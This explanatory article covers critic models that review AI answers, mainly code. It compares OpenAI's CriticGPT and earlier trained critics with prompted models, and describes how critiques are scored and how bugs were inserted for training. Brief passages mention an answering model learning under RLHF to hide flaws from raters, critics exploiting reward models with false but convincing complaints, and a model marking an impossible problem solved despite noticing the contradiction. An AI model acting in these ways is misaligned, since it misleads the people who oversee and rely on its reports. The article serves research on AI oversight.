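# Critic models trained with reinforcement learning compared with prompted frontier models

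## What a critic model is and how its critiques are scored

A critic model is a language model that takes a question and an answer and writes a critique of the answer. The critique points out problems, usually in several comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer. Its reader is normally a person who has to judge the answer, such as a contractor rating a chatbot's replies or a programmer deciding whether to accept a code change. Much of the research concerns code, where people can settle more easily than in ordinary conversation whether a reported problem is real.

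Developers can instruct a general model to act as a reviewer (a prompted critic), or train a model further on critiques or on people's judgements of critiques (a trained critic). The best-known trained critic is CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 and announced in June 2024. People still disagree about whether such training adds anything that a stronger general model would not provide, and much of the disagreement depends on how they score critiques.

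### Why raters need help

Much of a chatbot's behaviour comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and developers train the model to produce more like the ones rated highly. RLHF works only as well as the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) describes how, as ChatGPT becomes more accurate, its remaining mistakes become more subtle and harder for raters to spot. Raters may then reward answers that contain errors they missed.

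In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, the CriticGPT paper, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) measured how well paid human raters find bugs. The raters came from the pool that rated ChatGPT's answers and had a median of five years' experience with Python. They spent around fifty minutes on a typical answer and could run the code and look things up. They still caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than ChatGPT did when simply prompted to review. The researchers attribute this mainly to short reviews, then to gaps in the raters' knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with particular Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They also think some people could surely beat the models, so the result applies to ordinary paid raters, not the best human reviewers.

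The problem also occurs outside code. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had 475 online participants check the factual accuracy of AI-written sentences. Individual ratings were correct 75.1% of the time, compared with 87.7% for an AI rater with a search engine. The participants had no particular skill in fact-checking, though, and taking a majority vote among them raised their accuracy to 80.6%.

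Reviewers also have more to check. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at one large software company. Among those who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since people began writing code with AI, and 22% said it had become easier. More reported an increase in subtly incorrect code (40%) than a decrease (26%). These figures are the impressions of the people doing the reviewing, not counts of bugs.

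A critic lets these readers check a specific claim about a particular line instead of searching the whole program for anything that might be wrong. When McAleese and colleagues gave contractors a pre-filled critique, the contractors commonly kept some comments and deleted others, and less often added their own.

### An example: the file that should stay closed

The CriticGPT paper illustrates a critic's job with a task from *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022). The task is to write a Python function that opens the file at a given path but refuses any file outside the directory `/safedir`. ChatGPT's answer made both paths absolute with `os.path.abspath`, then used `startswith()` to check whether the file's path begins with the directory's.

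This function blocks the obvious attack but can still open files outside `/safedir`. If somebody asks for `/safedir/../etc/passwd`, `abspath` resolves the path to `/etc/passwd`, and the function refuses. But `startswith()` compares characters without checking where a folder's name ends, so the function accepts `/safedir_backup/keys.txt`, which is in a different directory. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability*, a documentation page for a code-scanning tool, describes the same flaw in Java, where the check also accepts sibling directories whose names begin with the same characters unless the permitted directory's name ends in a slash.

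Symbolic links, which are folder entries that point to another location, create another vulnerability. A link inside `/safedir` can point anywhere on the machine, and `abspath` does not follow it. According to Python's *os.path* documentation, `realpath` resolves such links.

CriticGPT correctly commented that the faulty line could be exploited through symbolic links or similarly named directories. It recommended `os.path.commonpath` or something more robust. Because `commonpath` compares whole folder names, it fixes the problem with similarly named directories, but it doesn't fix the one with symbolic links unless the code also calls `realpath`.

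The mistake is common. In the study by Perry and colleagues, 12% of participants with an AI assistant wrote a secure solution to this task, compared with 29% of those without one. The assistant's suggestions often checked only the start of the path. *CVE-2026-34451*, a March 2026 entry in NIST's vulnerability database for the US government, describes a prefix check with the same missing separator in a software kit published by Anthropic, which makes Claude.

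CriticGPT also criticized ChatGPT's function for opening files only for reading, which the task did not prohibit, and for printing error messages that might expose internal details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that it overstated how serious these points were. A rater therefore receives one important finding mixed with minor objections, and any scoring method has to account for both.

### Prompting, fine-tuning and RLHF

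A prompted critic needs only instructions, and the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) don't change. McAleese and colleagues gave ChatGPT and CriticGPT the same prompt, which they had adjusted by hand until ChatGPT followed the required format. ChatGPT had already been trained extensively as a general assistant, including with RLHF, but it had not been trained specifically to write critiques.

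The simplest way to add that is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples that people have written. For a critic, each example would contain a question, an answer and a good critique, and training would adjust the model's weights to make that critique more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, treats the technique as standard practice and also calls it instruction fine-tuning. The weakness of fine-tuning a critic this way is that if people miss bugs, the critiques they write for the model to copy will leave them out.

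In RLHF, people rate outputs, which is usually quicker and easier than writing good ones. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, describes the usual method. After supervised fine-tuning, developers train a reward model to predict, as a single number, how highly people would rate a response to a given prompt. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model discourages responses that exploit the reward model's errors. CriticGPT was trained similarly, with people rating critiques, mostly of code into which contractors had deliberately inserted bugs.

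### What the raters score

Suppose one critique correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while another contains two minor quibbles and nothing untrue. It is hard to say which is better without deciding what matters. McAleese and colleagues therefore asked contractors about several qualities separately:

- *Critique-bug inclusion* is whether the critique mentions a particular bug specified in advance. For the function above, that could be the faulty prefix check.
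- *Comprehensiveness* is whether the critique leaves out no clear and severe problem.
- A *hallucinated bug* is a problem that the critique reports and that does not exist.
- A *nitpick* is a complaint that is true or arguable but too minor to be useful.

Contractors also gave each critique an overall rating. They agreed with one another more about critique-bug inclusion than about the other qualities, probably because they had a description of the bug. To judge comprehensiveness, a rater has to notice what a critique has missed, which raters do poorly.

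For both nitpicks and fake problems, the form records only whether a critique contains at least one. A critique with one invented bug among six comments gets the same answer as a critique with six invented bugs, so the resulting rates are proportions of critiques, not of individual comments.

### Blind comparisons and Elo scores

Contractors saw four critiques of the same answer side by side, without knowing which came from a person and which from a model, and scored each one from 1 to 7 on qualities such as comprehensiveness. The researchers then compared the scores in pairs, so a critique that got a 2 for comprehensiveness beat one that got a 1, even though both scores were low. They compared scores this way because people are more consistent when ranking critiques of one answer than when scoring critiques of different answers.

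To summarise all these pairings, the researchers fitted Elo scores, a rating system familiar from chess. If critic A has the score R_A and critic B has the score R_B, the estimated probability that a contractor prefers A's critique is

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

Ties count as half a win and half a loss. The probability of winning depends only on the gap between the two scores. It is 50% when the scores are equal, about 64% with a lead of 100 points, and about 91% with a lead of 400.

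An Elo lead on overall quality means raters preferred one critic's work more often. It does not show how many bugs the critic found, and McAleese and colleagues warn that style can sway preferences. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no reference bug, and agreed more when they had one.

### Precision and recall

Precision and recall are two older measures that count individual reports. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), a comparison of models for code review, follows the usual definitions, in which precision is the share of reported problems that are real and recall is the share of real problems that the critic reports. McAleese and colleagues use the terms only as an analogy, comparing critique-bug inclusion and comprehensiveness to recall, and freedom from spurious claims to precision. They found that longer critiques tend to catch more bugs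 but also contain more hallucinated bugs and nitpicks.

An invented example shows why both measures are necessary. Two critics review code that contains exactly 20 real bugs, and neither critic reports the same bug twice.

| Invented example | Critic A | Critic B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 40 | 15 |
| Comments that are right | 12 | 9 |
| Comments that are wrong | 28 | 6 |
| Precision | 12/40 = 30% | 9/15 = 60% |
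| Recall | 12/20 = 60% | 9/20 = 45% |

A catches three more bugs than B but raises 22 more false alarms, and somebody has to check every one of them. Neither critic is better on both measures, so the rate of bugs caught isn't enough to choose between them. A common compromise is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on which B scores higher, 0.51 to 0.40. But F1 treats the two measures as equally important, and a team guarding a payment system may well care more about catching bugs and prefer A.

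A and B may also be the same model. A critic's operating point is its combination of precision and recall, and instructions to report everything, or only what is certain, can change it.

A real reviewer can score well on a measure like precision and poorly on one like recall. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested review systems on 174 code changes, each with one known defect, and used AI models as judges. Of the comments made by Gemini Code Assist, a commercial reviewer from Google, 78.0% were useful, but it identified the known defect in only 8.1% of the changes. These figures only approximate precision and recall, because the useful comments include style suggestions and a change may contain other, unlabelled defects. Measuring recall properly requires a complete list of the bugs, which is very hard to get for real code.

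### Three different comparisons

The question "Is a trained critic better than a prompted one?" can mean at least three things, and answering one may not help answer the others.

1. Does training on critiques improve a given model? To find out, researchers have to start from one model and compare a version trained for critique with a version that only gets a prompt. McAleese and colleagues came close to this by starting CriticGPT and ChatGPT from the same checkpoint, a saved state of the model's weights. ChatGPT then received more training than CriticGPT, however, so the two differ in the amount of training as well as the kind.

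2. Can a smaller trained critic match a larger prompted one? This is mostly a question about cost, since a developer could pay for thousands of ratings of critiques or put the money into a bigger general model. The answer may change whenever a stronger general model comes out.

3. How much do tools and context add to either kind of critic? A reviewer that sees only the changed lines can miss how they interact with the rest of the program. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, gave OpenAI's GPT-5 access to the whole code repository and the ability to run code. It caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, without any extra training. Dedicated training for code review then improved the results further. Anyone who compared the trained reviewer, with its tools, to a plain GPT-5 looking only at the changed lines would credit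 the training with gains that came partly from the tools.

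## The 2022 summary critics: supervised training compared with prompting

Two years before it announced CriticGPT, OpenAI had compared a trained critic with a prompted one on summaries instead of code. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to imitate human-written critiques. They did not use reinforcement learning to train the critics, so their results are evidence about supervised fine-tuning, not RLHF.

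### The task and the training data

The underlying task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting or an article's domestic violence statistics. Contractors wrote over 6,000 questions about more than 2,000 short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, along with summaries that answered them. They usually included a question on a topic that the passage didn't cover, for which the right answer was blank.

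The researchers collected the data in rounds. Contractors first wrote summaries, and the researchers trained a model on them. Contractors then wrote critiques of the model's summaries, each about a single problem, and rewrote the summaries to fix the problems. After more training, the model wrote critiques, and contractors marked which ones were valid and helpful. The researchers trained the final models on all of these tasks together. The examples below concern a story about a king called Steve, who turns out to be a character in the video game Minecraft.

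| Task | Example of the output | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Answer the question | The story is set in a medieval kingdom | 6,235 |
| Predict whether the answer has a flaw | Yes | 31,279 |
| Write a critique | The answer should mention that the setting is a video game | 15,277 |
| Predict whether a critique is helpful | Yes | 41,724 |
| Rewrite the answer | The story is set in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft | 14,323 |

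The same model learned both to answer and to criticise, so as a critic it should have had access to anything it had learned about its own mistakes.

The researchers repeated the training with five pre-trained models of different strengths. They ranked the models by how well each one predicted human-written examples held back from fine-tuning, because OpenAI had pre-trained the models on different data and their sizes were therefore not directly comparable.

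### Picking the best of several critiques

People's judgements of critiques entered the system through the helpfulness labels. Given a passage, a question, an answer and a critique, the model estimates how likely a person is to call the critique helpful. The researchers turned its probabilities for the words "Yes" and "No" into a score:

$$\text{helpfulness score} = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes}) + P(\text{No})}$$

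In best-of-N selection, the critic writes N critiques of the same answer, a model fitted to human judgements scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. RLHF also uses such a model, but best-of-N selection happens after training and leaves the critic's weights unchanged.

In one published sample, a summary of the US Secretary of State's views on human rights used "principals" instead of "principles". The critic produced five different critiques, all about that word. The three that gave the right correction scored between 0.58 and 0.73, while the two that proposed adding an "l" or an "a" scored 0.13 and 0.15. The scorer rated the correct critiques higher, but even the top-rated one only fixed a spelling mistake. Saunders and colleagues suspected that it might score nitpicks above severe problems, and expected a model trained to predict severity to do better.

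When large models rewrote a summary to address a critique, the rewrite appeared better than one made without a critique, but only if the critique had been chosen by best-of-N selection. Some of that advantage may have come from the extra computation. The best of eight rewrites made without critiques was possibly better still.

### The trained critic against the prompted one

The researchers' prompted critic was an InstructGPT-style model that started from the same pre-trained model as the best of their trained critics. They prompted it with instructions alone, and separately with a few worked examples. Contractors judged critiques of summaries in which people had already found a flaw. The trained critic's critiques were helpful more often than the prompted model's, but human critiques were helpful substantially more often than either.

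The researchers were surprised by how helpful the prompted model's critiques were, since it had not been trained on the task. They concluded that the InstructGPT models then available to the public could critique well from instructions alone.

Both critics started from the same model, so comparing them is a fairly clean test of whether training on critiques improves a given model. However, the prompted model had been trained with RLHF as a general assistant and the trained critic had not, so the comparison is between two kinds of training.

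The result also doesn't show how many of a summary's flaws each critic would find, or how often it would criticise a summary with nothing wrong. The researchers forced the trained critic to write a critique even when the answer was perfect. They relied on the separate flaw prediction to decide whether to ask for a critique.

### Whether the critiques helped people

In the main experiment, contractors wrote as many critiques of a summary as they could. Some worked alone, while others also saw up to eight critiques from the trained critic, sorted by helpfulness score, and could adopt any of them with a click. The assisted contractors found about 50% more problems in roughly the same time. Minor problems made up the largest share of the increase, but assisted contractors also found more major and critical ones. They criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% for contractors working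 alone, and gave the summaries an average rating of 4.9 out of 7, compared with 5.6.

Those figures could mean that people accepted whatever the critic suggested. To check, the researchers had contractors write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted, much as contractors later inserted bugs for CriticGPT. Assisted readers found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for unassisted readers. The writers of the misleading summaries judged 71% of the critiques from assisted readers to be valid, compared with 73% from unassisted readers, so precision hardly changed. The average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96 with assistance.

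One of the misleading summaries claimed that Azerbaijan's Ministry of Internal Affairs prevents offences by judges, although the passage gave it no authority over them. The unassisted reader complained about two omissions but missed the false claim. The assisted reader adopted one of the model's critiques, which identified the false claim.

This is good evidence that the trained critic helped, but it doesn't show that the training was necessary. No group of readers received critiques from the prompted model, so nobody knows how much of the improvement a prompted critic would have produced.

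The task was also easy. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022), acknowledges that people understand summaries well and need only about ten minutes to evaluate one. An earlier experiment was less encouraging. Contractors chose the better of two summaries, and the researchers measured their accuracy against the combined judgement of five unassisted people. Critiques written by people significantly improved a single contractor's accuracy, but the improvement from the model's critiques was small enough to be noise.

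A former colleague of the team reviewed the results on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, in a post also called *AI written critiques help humans notice flaws*. The reviewer considered the misleading summaries the cleanest test and the assistance "a little bit helpful". The reviewer thought the work was probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI outputs in a realistic setting, but not yet a convincing demonstration that the approach would work for alignment in practice.

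### Larger models as critics of their own work

Larger models wrote helpful critiques of their own summaries more often than smaller models did, even though larger models' summaries are better and their remaining flaws are harder to find. Contractors found nothing to criticise in over 30% of the strongest model's summaries, compared with fewer than 15% of the weakest model's. The larger models' critiques were still helpful more often when the researchers counted only summaries in which people had found a flaw.

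All five models had received the same kind of critique training, so this trend shows how trained critics improve with scale. It doesn't show whether prompted critics improve at the same rate, which someone choosing between more training and a larger model would want to know.

The trend was less consistent on four artificial tasks, such as adding six-digit numbers, where a program could check each critique. Saunders and colleagues had no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental, but they didn't know whether it would disappear if both the answering model and the critic were trained with reinforcement learning. Their doubt is reasonable because RLHF can teach an answering model to hide flaws from raters as well as to remove them, and it's unclear whether reinforcement learning would improve the critic enough to keep up.

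### Knowing that an answer is flawed without saying why

A model may correctly predict that an answer has a flaw but fail to write a critique that explains it. The researchers called the difference between these abilities the gap between discrimination and critique. If the gap is large, the critic is leaving out problems that better training might get it to report.

To measure the gap, the researchers had a model write two summaries answering the same question, then chose between them in two ways. One method kept the summary that the model predicted was less likely to have a flaw. In the other, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person rejected the summary whose critique identified the more severe real problem. The researchers then compared the quality of the summaries that each method kept.

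They could express quality as a win rate against a single summary from the same model. Suppose that single summary is one of the two candidates. A perfect method would keep the other one half of the time, and win, and would keep the same one the other half, which counts as a tie. Its win rate would be

$$\frac{1}{2} \times 1 + \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{1}{2} = 75\%$$

Selecting summaries by the model's flaw predictions worked better than selecting them by its critiques, by about the same margin at every scale. The critiques did worse even though a person could throw out the invalid ones. Showing the person eight critiques of each summary helped, but still seemed to work less well than the flaw predictions. Among the artificial tasks, flaw predictions did better on logic puzzles, and critiques did better on addition and reading comprehension.

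OpenAI interpreted the gap on summaries as a sign that models can detect some problems that they can't or don't put into words. But a flaw prediction can also be right for reasons that would make no sense in a critique. The researchers give the example of a model that recognises the writing style of a contractor whose summaries often contain mistakes. That model would have no specific problem to report, so better critique training might not close the whole gap. McAleese and colleagues later looked for the gap in code, but their critics often caught bugs that their flaw predictors missed, and the team left the question open.

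The opposite failure also occurs, even in recent models. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) describes a test in which a gauge reading contradicted the rest of the problem. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent with the stated assumptions, but still returned a solution marked as solved. OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra identified the same contradiction and reported that it could not solve the problem. A program that checked only Fable's verdict would have missed the flaw that a person reading the whole reply would have seen.

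### Adding reinforcement learning to the same recipe

Saunders and colleagues listed the lack of reinforcement learning as a limitation, but they released their data, which let others try the missing step.

Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*, fine-tuned a small model to imitate the released critiques and then trained it further with reinforcement learning. For each critique, GPT-3 revised the summary, and the critic's reward depended on how closely the wording of the revision matched a human-written summary. Averaging their three measures of word overlap gives these scores out of 100:

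| Feedback given to GPT-3 | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Critiques from the supervised critic | 50.1 |
| Only the instruction "Improve the answer." | 50.4 |
| Critiques after reinforcement learning | 52.0 |
| Human critiques | 54.8 |

Imitation alone was no better here than a generic instruction, and reinforcement learning produced a small gain. However, the critic had only 770 million parameters, and GPT-3 was more than 200 times larger. The reward also involved no human judgement of the critiques, so a critique could receive a high reward for leading GPT-3 to produce the expected wording, whether or not it described a flaw accurately.

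In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that critics rewarded only through revisions learned to give more useful feedback but did not become reliable at telling right answers from wrong ones. They worked mainly on mathematics, where a computer can check the final answer. Depending on the exact reward, a critic either became too cautious and left wrong answers in place, or became too aggressive and led the answering model to change right ones.

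They solved this by rewarding the critic first for correct verdicts alone, then for successful revisions as well. With a 3-billion-parameter model on a standard set of mathematics problems, the critic's verdicts were correct 82.8% of the time after both stages, compared with 55.5% after supervised fine-tuning alone. The accuracy of the revised answers rose much less, from 44.2% to 48.6%.

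## How CriticGPT was trained

Saunders and colleagues had trained their critics to imitate human-written critiques. OpenAI instead rewarded CriticGPT for critiques that people rated highly. McAleese and colleagues took questions and answers from the data OpenAI was already collecting to train ChatGPT. They selected answers in which at least half the lines were Python and kept only the largest block of code from each.

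The process had six steps:

1. A contractor edits ChatGPT's code to insert a subtle bug, then describes the bug as if they had found it in a code review.
2. The contractor checks that an existing critic misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor rates three model-written critiques of the altered code alongside their own description.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall ratings.
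5. They use reinforcement learning to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.
6. When the finished critic reviews new code, a search procedure generates many critiques and picks one.

The code was short, and OpenAI listed this as a limitation. Answers with inserted bugs averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words). Trębacz and colleagues, who later built OpenAI's code reviewer for everyday use, wrote that CriticGPT had shaped their methods but was designed for simpler tasks and wasn't suitable for deployment.

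### Inserting bugs that a critic misses

In the paper's illustration, a user asks for a Python function that makes a list of `n` lists. ChatGPT's answer, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, correctly creates `n` separate lists. The contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`, which looks equivalent but creates `n` references to the same list. If the program later adds an item to one list, the item appears in all of them.

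The contractor then runs a critic on the altered code. In the illustration, the critic's only criticism is that the function's name isn't very descriptive, so the contractor can submit the bug. If the critic had found the bug, the contractor would have had to insert a trickier one.

The rule of one miss in three mostly filters out easy bugs. Suppose a critic has probability *p* of catching a particular bug each time, and its attempts are independent. The probability that it misses the bug at least once in three attempts is

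$$1 - p^3$$

A bug that the critic catches half the time would pass the test 87.5% of the time, while one that it catches 90% of the time would pass only 27% of the time. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce the rule strictly, but they still found that it made the bugs noticeably subtler for both the critics and themselves.

The researchers updated the contractors' critic twice while collecting data. Contractors chose many of the training bugs because ChatGPT had missed them, and many others because an early version of CriticGPT had. The researchers held back some of the inserted bugs for testing. If contractors chose those in the same way, ChatGPT probably scores lower on them than it would on bugs chosen without a critic, and CriticGPT probably does too, though the effect is less direct.

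Inserted bugs could also leave traces of editing that a critic might learn to recognise without understanding the bug. To check, the researchers trained classifiers to predict whether somebody had tampered with the code. Small models struggled, and accuracy improved smoothly with size, so the edits probably left no easily detected traces. Large models could still have used subtler traces as well as the bugs themselves.

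### Why the researchers inserted bugs

Jan Leike, a co-author of the CriticGPT paper, had recommended planting flaws more than a year earlier. *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) explains that a good test of AI assistance needs a realistic task that people find hard to judge, and a way to know the right judgement. Such tasks rarely come with a known answer. But if somebody deliberately damages a real answer, researchers know the new version is worse, even if nobody knows how good the original was. Saunders and colleagues had used misleading summaries this way as a test, and the CriticGPT team also used planted flaws for training.

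McAleese and colleagues used code with inserted bugs because they expected several problems with collecting ratings of critiques of unmodified code. Raters may be unable to verify an obscure claim about the code, or may not notice an important bug that every critique missed, and style may then sway their preferences. Many of ChatGPT's answers also contain no severe bug, so a critic would learn little about finding one from critiques of those answers. When a bug has been inserted, the rater knows at least one serious problem that a good critique should mention.

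Raters also agree more about which critique is better when they have a known bug to refer to. The researchers measured how often two contractors who had assessed the same pair of critiques preferred the same one. They compared agreement on code with inserted bugs to agreement on ordinary ChatGPT code that had received low ratings. However, nobody had selected the ordinary code for having a clearly described bug, so some of the difference may come from the code itself.

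Maja Trębacz worked on both CriticGPT and a later code reviewer. She and her colleagues hired very experienced software engineers to evaluate the later reviewer's comments, and found that even for them it was still very hard to tell whether a comment on somebody else's code was correct. Trębacz said she at first dismissed comments on her own code, then found after an hour's investigation that the reviewer was right.

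To test whether inserted bugs mattered, the CriticGPT team trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse at the team's compute budget, on both inserted and naturally occurring bugs. The researchers suspect that disagreement among the raters produced a worse reward model. That is plausible, but much of the unmodified code had no severe bugs, which could have had the same effect, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. This evidence is also weaker than the evidence for the main results because GPT-4, not people, scored these critiques.

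Inserted bugs may not resemble the mistakes a model would make. In a later talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) said that the distribution of inserted flaws "matters a lot" and that making it natural is quite difficult. A critic can become very good at finding the kinds of bugs contractors like to insert and still miss others, so it needs to be tested separately on natural errors.

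### Getting models to insert the errors

McAleese and colleagues called training models to insert bugs "a natural next step", and thought it could plausibly produce errors more like the assistant's own. In *SPC*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried this for mathematical reasoning. They trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model to replace a correct step in a solution with a subtly wrong one, and another copy to judge whether steps were correct. If the critic caught the error, it received a reward of +1 and the generator received −1; if it missed the error, the rewards were reversed. The critic also trained on correct steps, so it couldn't earn high rewards by calling every step wrong.

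Chen and colleagues used another model, not a person, to check whether each altered step was really wrong. The model completed the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. They kept the pair only if the original step led to the right answer at least 75% of the time and the altered step never did. During training, the critic's accuracy on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, rose from 70.8% to 77.7%. The method depends on problems with answers that a program can check, which many requests to a chatbot don't have.

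Models that insert bugs into code can also start producing unrealistic ones. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) describes training one model both to insert bugs and to fix them. With a simple prompt, the model ended up inserting superficial one-line changes. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) reports a similar problem when the only requirement is that a bug makes the program fail a test, and addresses it by tying bug generation to a reference collection of bugs. Both projects train models to repair code rather than write critiques, but a critic trained on such bugs would face the same problem.

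### From ratings to a reward

Contractors compared four critiques of each altered program, three from models and one made from their own description of the bug. If they had inserted several bugs, they recorded whether each critique mentioned each bug. They also explained their ratings, and a more experienced reviewer checked a random sample of their work.

Contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, although they occasionally preferred a model's. The contractors' critiques averaged 126 tokens, compared with 310 for the models' critiques of the same code, so this bias may have led the reward model to favour short critiques that concentrate on one bug.

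The paper describes code with inserted bugs as the large majority of the training data, but its token counts suggest a more even split. Dividing the totals by the average lengths gives these approximate numbers:

| Training data | Answers | Model-written critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Code with inserted bugs | 7,300 | 22,000 |
| Unmodified code | 5,700 | 23,000 |

The researchers collected these data over several months from models of many versions and sizes, then merged them into one training set. They trained the reward model on all the critique comparisons and as much of ChatGPT's ordinary comparison data as the compute budget allowed.

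The reward model learned to predict the contractors' overall ratings, not whether a critique found the inserted bug. Contractors were told to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive, concise and free of nitpicks. The inserted bug therefore affected the reward only by helping contractors decide on those ratings. A critique that found the bug could still rank below another that also found it but made fewer false claims.

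The researchers then trained the critic against this reward model, using only critique requests as prompts. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that PPO keeps training stable by limiting how much the model changes in each update.

Akyürek and colleagues, and other researchers after them, have rewarded critics for the revisions their critiques produce. Xie, Chen and colleagues did this for code, without human ratings, in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) argues that training directly on preferences between critiques does little to improve answers, and instead derives the reward from preferences between the revised answers. These rewards make sense when a model will use the critique to fix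 the code, but they fit CriticGPT's purpose less well because its reader has to judge the existing answer.

### The ChatGPT baseline

McAleese and colleagues wanted to know how much critique training contributed, so they kept their methods close to the ones used for ChatGPT. They also trained a version of ChatGPT with less compute, because the production version had received much more training than CriticGPT.

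| | ChatGPT | ChatGPT, less compute | CriticGPT (RL only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | Same | Same | Same |
| Prompt for writing critiques | Same | Same | Same |
| Training after the checkpoint | General assistant data | A subset of ChatGPT's data | RL on requests for critiques |
| Amount of training | Most | Similar to CriticGPT | Less than ChatGPT |

The version with less compute shows more clearly whether training on critiques improves a given model. Its training length and settings were closer to CriticGPT's, so the main difference is the type of training. The researchers also helped this baseline by choosing the checkpoint that caught the most inserted bugs on a validation set. CriticGPT (RL only) still did better, including on naturally occurring bugs.

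The comparison with the production ChatGPT is biased in both directions. ChatGPT had more data and compute, and the researchers had adjusted the shared prompt by hand to suit it. However, contractors judged critiques against detailed instructions for what a critique should look like, and ChatGPT didn't follow exactly those instructions. Leike called the comparison of win rates "somewhat unfair" for this reason. CriticGPT had learned from ratings that reflected the instructions, so some of its lead in overall preference may come from matching the expected format and style. A more detailed prompt might have given ChatGPT some of the same advantage.

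The number of inserted bugs caught depends less on style, but CriticGPT had a different advantage on this measure because the test bugs came from the same process as most of its training bugs. Leike pointed out that a model should do well on examples like the ones it trained on.

### Force Sampling Beam Search

CriticGPT's final critiques usually came from a search method called Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which makes the model keep generating criticisms and uses the reward model to choose among the results. FSBS doesn't change the critic's weights.

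The search works as follows:

1. Add the marker that opens a quotation, which forces the model to quote part of the code and comment on it. Sample *n* = 4 continuations.
2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best *k* = 2.
3. Remove the signal that ends each of these critiques, along with the last paragraph if it contains no quotation. Add the opening marker again and sample four continuations of each critique.
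4. Repeat the scoring and sampling until there have been *d* = 4 rounds in total.
5. From all the critiques generated in all four rounds, pick the one with the highest total score:

$$\text{total score} = \text{reward score} + \text{length modifier} \times \text{number of highlights}$$

A highlight is a quoted passage with a comment attached. The first round produces four critiques from a single starting point. Each of the other three rounds extends two critiques in four ways, producing eight more. The total is therefore

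$$n \times [k \times (d-1) + 1] = 4 \times (2 \times 3 + 1) = 28$$

Because the last step considers every round, a short critique from the first round can still beat the longer ones that came later. The length modifier determines how much lower a longer critique's reward score can be before the search prefers a shorter one. In this invented example, doubling the modifier changes which critique wins:

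| Invented example | Reward score | Highlights | Total with modifier 0.1 | Total with modifier 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short critique | 1.0 | 2 | **1.2** | 1.4 |
| Long critique | 0.7 | 4 | 1.1 | **1.5** |

Developers can change the balance between finding more bugs and making fewer false claims without retraining the critic. McAleese and colleagues tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT an average of two, three, four or five highlights per critique. The same settings gave ChatGPT four to seven, because its critiques were already longer.

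The search uses the same kind of reward model as the training. If the reward model gives a high score to a false but convincing complaint, reinforcement learning can make the critic more likely to write it, and the search can then select it from the 28 candidates.

### Which results include the search

Unless the paper specifies otherwise, "CriticGPT" means the model after reinforcement learning with FSBS, at the setting that averages four highlights. Some of its most important experiments used other versions:

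| Result | Version tested |
|---|---|
| Main comparisons with people and ChatGPT, including bugs caught and overall preference | RL and FSBS |
| Critiques written by people with CriticGPT's help | RL and FSBS |
| Effect of model size, and how much larger ChatGPT would need to be to match CriticGPT | RL only |
| Comparison with the ChatGPT trained on less compute | RL only |
| Search for errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had called "flawless" | RL only |
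| Help for people judging hard competition problems | Early critic without FSBS |

In the main comparisons, CriticGPT used the search and ChatGPT did not. CriticGPT's lead comes from the training and the search together, so the RL-only results are better evidence about the training.

The researchers also ran FSBS with ChatGPT, which had no special training in writing critiques, and used their reward model to choose among its critiques. This made the critiques more comprehensive, but the combined system is not a purely prompted critic because the reward model was trained on thousands of human ratings of critiques.

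## First view: training on critiques adds what scale alone would supply only at great cost

The main evidence for this view comes from the CriticGPT paper, in which McAleese and colleagues estimated that ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT without being trained on critiques. Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and it usually costs far more than the fine-tuning that follows. If the estimate is right, a developer who wants a better critic should pay for ratings of critiques before paying for a larger model.

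### CriticGPT against ChatGPT

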